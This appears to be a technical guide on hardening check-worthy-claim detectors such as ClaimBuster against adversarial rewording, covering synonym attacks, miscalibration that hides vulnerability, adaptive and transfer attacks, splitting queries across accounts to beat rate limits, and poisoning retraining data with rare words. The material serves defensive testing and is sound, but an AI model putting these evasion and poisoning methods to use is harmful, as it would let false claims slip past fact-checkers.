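Defences such as SAFER, DNE and ASCC look stronger in tests when they use the attacker's own synonyms. When Li and colleagues gave DNE and ASCC the attacker's synonym list, DNE's accuracy on news items under TextFooler rose from 28.7% to 44.9%, and ASCC's rose from 28.2% to 39.0%.

Even the lower figures may slightly overstate how well the defences work, because the defenders' and attackers' synonym lists overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

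A claim detector's team should therefore keep a second synonym list only for testing, taken from another source and reviewed in the same way. If accuracy under attack is 70% with the training list and 45% with the second list, the lower figure is the better estimate of accuracy against an outside attacker using a thesaurus.

### Scores that hide the attacker's progress

Over-confident scores can also make a detector look robust, because most attacks that use the scores stall when the scores hardly change. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed how large this effect can be by changing a model's confidence without changing any of its answers.

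They divided the model's raw outputs by a number called the temperature, $T$, before converting them into probabilities. With two labels, this gives

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_0)/T}}$$

Suppose a claim has a gap $z_1-z_0$ of 4, and a synonym swap lowers it to 3. At a temperature of 1, the score falls from 0.982 to 0.953 and the attacker keeps the swap. At a temperature of 0.1, the gaps become 40 and 30, and both scores are so close to 1 that a computer at normal precision would show no difference. The attacker may then drop the swap, even though it went a quarter of the way to flipping the label. The detector is no less vulnerable than before, because dividing both outputs by the same positive number never changes which is larger.

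Raina and colleagues tested this on short film reviews with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. Some training methods produced the same over-confidence by accident, because they rescaled the gradient to a fixed length. To remove it, the researchers calibrated each model by choosing the temperature that made its probabilities best fit the correct labels of unaltered texts. They ran the attack on the calibrated model and then gave the altered texts to the original one.

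| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 17.8% | not tested |
| The same model at a low temperature | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training, rescaled gradients | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi-AT, an adversarial training method | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD, rescaled gradients | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
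| ASCC, rescaled gradients | 87.8% | 54.3% | 15.1% |

Nearly all the apparent protection disappeared. A team that tested only with standard TextFooler would have concluded that these models were about three times as robust as an ordinary one.

The researchers also found a smaller gain in robustness that remained after calibration. Training at a temperature of 200 forces the model's raw outputs further apart. Combined with rescaled gradients, this training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.6% to 87.6%.

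### ClaimBuster's scores near 0 and 1

ClaimBuster's 2020 model could have this problem, since its scores on debate sentences clustered near 0 and 1. Meng and colleagues present the clustering as an advantage because it separates check-worthy sentences more clearly from the rest. It could also make an attack fail for reasons other than the model's robustness.

A model that is nearly always right should give extreme scores, so scores clustered at the extremes don't prove over-confidence. But the 2020 model was right about 91% of the time in cross-validation. If its average confidence in its answers is 99%, it is over-confident by about eight points. Meng and colleagues don't report the average, so the team would have to calculate it.

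Moderate over-confidence may not be enough to stop an attack. In tests by Raina and colleagues, the ordinary DeBERTa model had an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 89%, but TextFooler still reduced its accuracy to 17.8%. The strong illusion of robustness appeared in models with an average confidence of about 99.97%. Raina and colleagues produced this extreme confidence by rescaling gradients, even in ordinary training without perturbations. ClaimBuster's training also rescales a gradient, but only to set the size of the perturbation, so the finding doesn't apply directly to it.

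Rounding would make the problem worse. If an API returned four decimal places, every gap above about 9.9 would appear as 1.0000, so a swap that reduced the gap from 12 to 10.5 would seem to have no effect. An attacker with a copy of the model could read the raw gap instead, and the service's own team should also use the raw gap in its tests.

### Adaptive attacks

Calibrating a model before attacking it is one kind of adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. The tester works out how the defence changes the signal that an ordinary attack relies on, then finds a way to recover the signal or do without it.

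The tester's adjustment depends on the defence. If the model is over-confident, the tester calibrates its scores or uses its raw outputs. If the defence uses voting or random substitution, the tester averages the outputs of many copies. If the defence merges synonyms, the tester can concentrate the search on pairs of words with different codes. If the service also flags suspicious texts, an attack should count as successful only when the altered sentence gets past both the classifier and the detector.

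A label-only attack and a transfer attack from an undefended model can also test the defence, and neither requires a detailed understanding of it. Over-confident scores can't mislead the label-only attack. If either attack does better than one that uses the defended model's scores, the model is probably less robust than the score-based result suggests. If neither does better, the model may still be vulnerable, because transfer attacks can miss weaknesses. Raina and colleagues found that adversarial texts prepared on an ordinary model lowered the DDi-AT model's accuracy, but attacking the model after calibrating its scores lowered it further.

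Many defences have not had this kind of test. Some clean up a text before classifying it, using a diffusion model, which removes noise in small steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a 2026 survey, reports that nobody had yet tested these defences with an attack that calculates gradients through the cleaning step. PURE also needs an adaptive test, because Wang, Xiao and colleagues used three standard attacks, and their method includes a randomised calculation that could add noise to the scores.

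Claims that a defence avoids the trade-off between robustness and accuracy need particular care. In 2024, Yanyun Wang and colleagues proposed giving a classifier extra "dummy" classes to break the trade-off. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes an attack designed specifically for such defences. A claim detector's team can test its own defence before outsiders do by giving one member the weights, the code and a few weeks to break it, then reporting the classifier's lowest accuracy under that person's attacks.

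## Operating the hardened service in public

Once a hardened detector has passed its tests, its team has to decide who can use it, what it returns and what records to keep. Stricter rules slow attackers down but also make the service less useful to journalists and researchers.

### Who can use the existing services

ClaimBuster is more open than Full Fact or Google's Fact Check Tools. With the 2024 version of their paper, Meng and colleagues released the code, the labelled data, the API, the platform for collecting labels and several demonstration systems. In May 2026, a listing in the software directory SourceForge still offered a free API key to anyone who registered. The listing repeats the project's own description, so it is weak evidence of how the API works today.

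Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, sells access to its tools through a paid licence. The tools were once free for fact-checkers, according to Google News Initiative's *Scaling fact checking with Artificial Intelligence*. On its application form, Full Fact asks for the applicant's organisation, why they want access and whether they are a verified signatory of the International Fact-Checking Network. A BERT classifier labels each sentence by type of claim, such as a quantity, a cause or a prediction, instead of giving it a check-worthiness score. The tools discard predictions because nobody can verify them, sort the rest by topic and search for earlier fact-checks of the same claim. They process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Newer generative models also estimate how harmful a claim might be, according to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking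 Network, but fact-checkers decide what to investigate.

Google's Fact Check Tools API searches fact-checks that publishers have already written. Anyone with an API key can search, but only people with authorised access to a publisher's site can add or edit its entries. The API doesn't score new sentences, so rewording a claim could at most stop the search from finding a match.

| Service | Who gets access | What it returns | What it says about abuse |
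|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | Anyone with a free key | A score from 0 to 1 | Its builders warned of exploitation in 2020 |
| Full Fact | Organisations with a paid licence | Claim types, topics and matching fact-checks | Its description of the tools doesn't mention attacks |
| Google | Anyone with a key | Stored fact-checks | Google's general API terms apply |

Full Fact's licence and form make it harder for an attacker to gain access, but restricting access can also deprive fact-checkers of useful tools. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports a survey of 15 organisations that used its tools in Arabic. Thirteen said the tools made their work much faster, and seven could check speeches live for the first time. The organisations lost access in 2025 when Google cut its funding, which did them more damage than any attacker is known to have done. *Cost cuts and new donors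 help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google had supplied more than £1m of the charity's £2.9m income in 2024.

### What happens to ClaimBuster's lists

The harm from one hidden claim depends on how newsrooms use the list. Li (2021), who leads the ClaimBuster project, writes that the Duke newsletter recommends claims from CNN programmes, tweets, Facebook posts and the Congressional Record to *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times*, PolitiFact and others. When the newsletter was new, Glenn Kessler of the *Post* told Poynter (2018) that his team had picked one claim from it in a week. That newsroom therefore left most claims on the list unchecked, and hiding one would have mattered only if an editor would have chosen it.

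Automated systems have no editor at that stage. The Duke Reporters' Lab built Squash, which turned live speech into text, ran it through ClaimBuster and displayed matching fact-checks on screen. A claim hidden from ClaimBuster would never have reached the matching step. Squash also made many mistakes converting speech to text, so a detector in such a system has to handle accidental word changes as well as deliberate ones.

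### Early attacks on commercial services

Researchers have successfully attacked commercial text classifiers using only their public APIs. In 2017, Hossein Hosseini and colleagues misspelled abusive words, or put punctuation inside them, and sharply lowered the toxicity scores from Perspective, Google's service for rating comments. A year later, "TextBugger" reported successful attacks on commercial text-analysis services, including Amazon's. Both results describe the services as they were then, and a company can replace the model behind an API at any time. The attacks also relied heavily on misspellings, which synonym defences don't cover.

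### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given period. Aldahoul and Zaki criticise many published attacks for ignoring such limits and the cost of API calls. However, an attack on a short text needs fewer queries than many honest users send.

TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries to attack a short review of a film. A researcher scoring a debate needs one query per sentence, and the 2016 primary debates averaged 1,464 sentences each. The table compares the attack with debate scoring under different daily query limits.

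| Queries per account per day | Short texts one account can attack | Accounts needed to attack 20 texts in a day | Time to score one debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One every 4 days | 68 | 30 days |
| 170 | 1 a day | 20 | 9 days |
| 1,000 | 5 a day | 4 | 2 days |
| 5,000 | 29 a day | 1 | Same day |

A limit of 50 would make the service almost useless for studying debates, yet an attacker with four free accounts could still alter one sentence a day. The attacker can easily split the work among the accounts because TextFooler's word deletions don't depend on one another's results. Requiring a telephone number or an institutional address for each key would make extra accounts more expensive, but it would also exclude some volunteers and people who need anonymity.

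An attacker who searches on a local copy of the model gets round the limit completely and uses the service only to check the results. Suppose the attacker prepares 20 altered versions of a claim and each has a 15% chance of fooling the service, about the rate at which TextFooler's examples transferred between quite different models. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one version works would be

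$$1-0.85^{20}\approx 0.96$$

and testing them all would take 20 queries. In practice, versions of one sentence tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure would be lower. But a copy trained on the same data should also transfer better than 15%.

Rate limits are still worth having. In 2020 each of ClaimBuster's neural models ran on a single consumer graphics card, and one careless program could have slowed the service for everyone. A limit of 1,500 queries a day for ordinary keys would let anyone score a debate, and newsrooms the team knows could have higher limits. An attacker could still use each ordinary account to attack about eight short sentences a day, so the team shouldn't count on the limit for security.

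### Rounded scores and bare labels

A service can make the search harder for an attacker who sees its scores by returning them less precisely, but rounding to one decimal place is not enough. In the toy example, the original sentence about the mayor scored 0.81, and replacing "cut" with "slashed", "reduced" or "trimmed" gave 0.84, 0.77 and 0.52. Rounded, these four scores are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The attacker can still see immediately that "trimmed" works best, and then that substituting "financing" lowers the score to 0.4.

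Rounding hides more when the scores are extreme, as ClaimBuster's often are. At two decimal places, every score from 0.995 upwards appears as 1.00, so an attacker who lowers a claim's score from 0.9995 to just below a cutoff of 0.999 sees no change. Honest users also can't rank the claims that appear as 1.00. The team can avoid this problem if it orders its own list by exact scores and publishes rounded ones.

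Returning only labels seems to protect a service too little to justify withholding check-worthiness scores from newsrooms. A newsroom facing hundreds of checkable sentences would have to rank them itself. PivotAttack flipped nearly half of BERT's correct answers on short reviews with 100 label-only queries, and an attacker with a local copy of the model still sees exact scores. Withholding scores would be easier to justify if they were of doubtful value. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues took that view in 2018, according to Meng and colleagues, arguing that professional fact-checkers should decide how important a claim is. Their own model sorts sentences only into checkable and not checkable.

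### Runs of near-identical queries

An attack program leaves an unusual record of queries, because it sends the same sentence dozens of times with small changes. The service can measure the overlap between two sentences as

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{different words found in both}}{\text{different words found in either}}$$

"The mayor cut funding for the city's libraries" and the same sentence with "trimmed financing" in place of "cut funding" share five of their nine distinct words, an overlap of 0.56. Swapping four words in a 20-word sentence with no repeated words gives an overlap of 16/24, or 0.67. A rule might flag any account that sends more than 30 sentences in a day that each overlap with the same sentence by at least 0.5.

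TextFooler would usually trigger this rule on a sentence of ordinary length. The rule would miss the toy attack, which took only 14 queries, and CAMOUFLAGE, the rewriting attack that makes at most 10 attempts. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts. To catch that, the service would have to compare texts across all its users, which means keeping more of what they submit.

Some honest users would trigger the rule. A program that scores tweets may send many copies of a popular post, and a captioning system may resubmit a sentence each time it corrects a word. Academics testing the service's robustness would look exactly like attackers. The team should therefore slow a flagged account's requests, ask its owner for an explanation, and offer registered researchers an exemption.

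The query log could also help the service catch claims that were reworded to avoid detection. Suppose a speechwriter tests 170 versions of a claim through the API and the politician then delivers the last one. When the sentence appears in the captions, the service could find the earlier versions in its log and, if one of them scored 0.81, rank the spoken sentence by that higher score. An attacker could abuse this by submitting a check-worthy variant of a trivial remark to push the remark up the list, so a person should confirm each change. This use of the log would make it riskier to prepare an attack through the public API, but it needs testing and doesn't work against someone who tested versions on a local copy of the classifier.

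### A private model and human reviewers

A team can use one model for the public API and another, with private training data, to produce the newsroom list. An altered sentence that works against the public model must then also work against the private one to affect the list. The two models should differ in more than their random starting points, since similar models are likely to share weaknesses.

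Running both models on the monitored text takes more computing power, and outsiders can no longer explain the list from the scores they see. This conflicts with one of the ClaimBuster team's aims in deploying the neural models, which was to let other researchers test and verify them. The private model also becomes less private over time, because every published list reveals some of its decisions. A reasonable compromise would be to disclose that a second model exists, publish its accuracy, and let outside researchers test it under an agreement.

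The second model is useful for choosing what people should review. For a top-20 list, the borderline sentences are those ranked near the cutoff, not those scoring near 0.5. Reading the 100 sentences just below the cutoff, at 15 seconds each, would take a reviewer 25 minutes a day. This would catch a claim that an attacker had moved from 0.97 to 0.955, but it would miss the toy sentence at 0.38, which could be thousands of places further down.

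Reviewing the sentences on which the two models disagree most would be a more efficient way to find such a claim than reading random low-scoring sentences. A sentence that scores 0.38 on the public model and 0.90 on the private one is worth checking, whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary error. If 10 of 4,880 sentences are altered claims, a random sample of 100 has only about a 19% chance of including one.

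Reviewers are expensive for organisations that are already losing staff. Tobitt reports that Full Fact cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce, at the end of 2025. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts 10 fact-checking projects that started in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped posting.

### Retraining on logged attacks

A team can learn from logged attacks which words real attackers try, which no synonym list can supply. The team would group the near-identical queries, pick out the versions that scored much lower than the original, have people label them, and add the confirmed errors to the training data. It could also let users report wrong predictions, as does BRENDA, a fact-checking tool described in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals*. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) suggests tuning claim detectors on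 fact-checkers' opinions of the scores.

This process also lets an attacker poison the training data, and the danger is greatest with rare words. If "trimmed" appears in only two training sentences and an attacker gets another 20 accepted with the label "not check-worthy", the additions add 0.2% to ClaimBuster's 9,674 sentences but make up 91% of those containing "trimmed". A cap on each user's share of the whole dataset would not prevent this, so the team also needs to check how new data changes the balance of labels for each word, especially rare ones.

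Copying labels automatically from the original sentence would make poisoning easy, so people should label every logged example. ClaimBuster already screens its volunteer coders with hidden test sentences, and its published payment formula shows how strict the screening is. For a coder who skips nothing and labels sentences of average length, the formula of Meng and colleagues simplifies to

$$\text{pay in cents}=10-94.5\,e$$

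where $e$ is the share of test sentences that the coder gets wrong. To count as high-quality, a coder must earn at least 5 cents per sentence and have labelled at least 100 sentences. The highest permitted error rate is therefore about 5.3%, or one test sentence in 19. This keeps out careless coders, but not an attacker who labels well and lies only about one politician. For logged attacks, the team should use coders it knows, hide which account sent each text, and mix in ordinary sentences.

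The log will also miss the most capable attackers, who work on a local copy of the model. Retraining only on logged attacks would mainly improve the model's resistance to the kinds of attacks the service already catches. The team should therefore use the log to supplement fresh attacks it generates itself.

Storing submitted texts puts honest users at risk. A journalist may submit part of an unpublished interview, and a campaign may submit a draft speech. A leak of these texts could reveal a source or the subject of an investigation. In the European Union, text that links an identifiable person to a political opinion counts as sensitive personal data.

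The service should tell users what it keeps and why before they submit anything. Google offers a small precedent by making developers who use its API responsible for telling their users that the software will contribute data to a shared collection called Data Commons. A claim-detection service could delete ordinary queries after a week, keep only the groups it has flagged, and ask separately for permission to train on anything else. Newsrooms that handle confidential material should be able to turn off logging entirely, even though the service could not then monitor their accounts for attacks.

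### A release checklist

The team should write down its release conditions before it sees the new model's results, because a small drop in performance is easy to excuse after months of work. The numbers below are starting points for a service that sends newsrooms a daily list of the top 20 claims.

1. Set the limits on ordinary performance. For example, recall may fall by at most two percentage points and the false-positive rate may rise by at most 0.2. On the 2019 CheckThat! transcripts, a rise of 0.2 points would mean 14 more false alarms.
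2. Keep a holdout of about 2,000 unaltered sentences from debates that never enter the training data. If 29% are check-worthy, the permitted loss of recall is about 12 missed claims. Have someone read those claims, since 12 errors about one party or topic would be worse than 12 scattered ones.
3. Replace part of the holdout each year. Political vocabulary changes, and a team that makes every decision on the same sentences will gradually fit the model to them.
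4. Run new attacks, not only saved ones, after every update, including changes to the tokenizer, the text-cleaning step, the score rounding or the cutoff.
5. Train a fresh local copy from whatever the public can see, and measure how many attacks transfer from it to the new model. If the team is about to publish more code or data, include that material.
6. Refuse the release if valid attacks hide more claims than they did with the current model, unless the team can explain the difference as chance.
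7. Run the old and new models side by side on the live feed for a week without showing users the new scores. Read every sentence that enters or leaves the top 20.
8. Release to a few newsrooms first, record the version number with every score, and keep the old model ready to run.

The rollback rule also needs a numerical threshold. Suppose fact-checkers normally judge 14 of the 20 sentences listed each day to be check-worthy, or 70 of 100 over five days. The team could restore the old model if the five-day count falls below 60. If the sentences were independent, chance alone would trigger a rollback in about 1% of five-day periods.

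That rule detects a list full of trivial remarks but not missing claims, so the old model should keep running in the background for the first month. If the old model ranks a sentence in its top 20 and the new model ranks it below 100th, a person should read it. Three confirmed omissions in a week could justify a rollback. Before switching back, the team should check whether anyone is exploiting the weakness that the update fixed. If so, it can restore the old model for the newsroom list and have a person review the sentences on which the two models disagree until a corrected version is ready.
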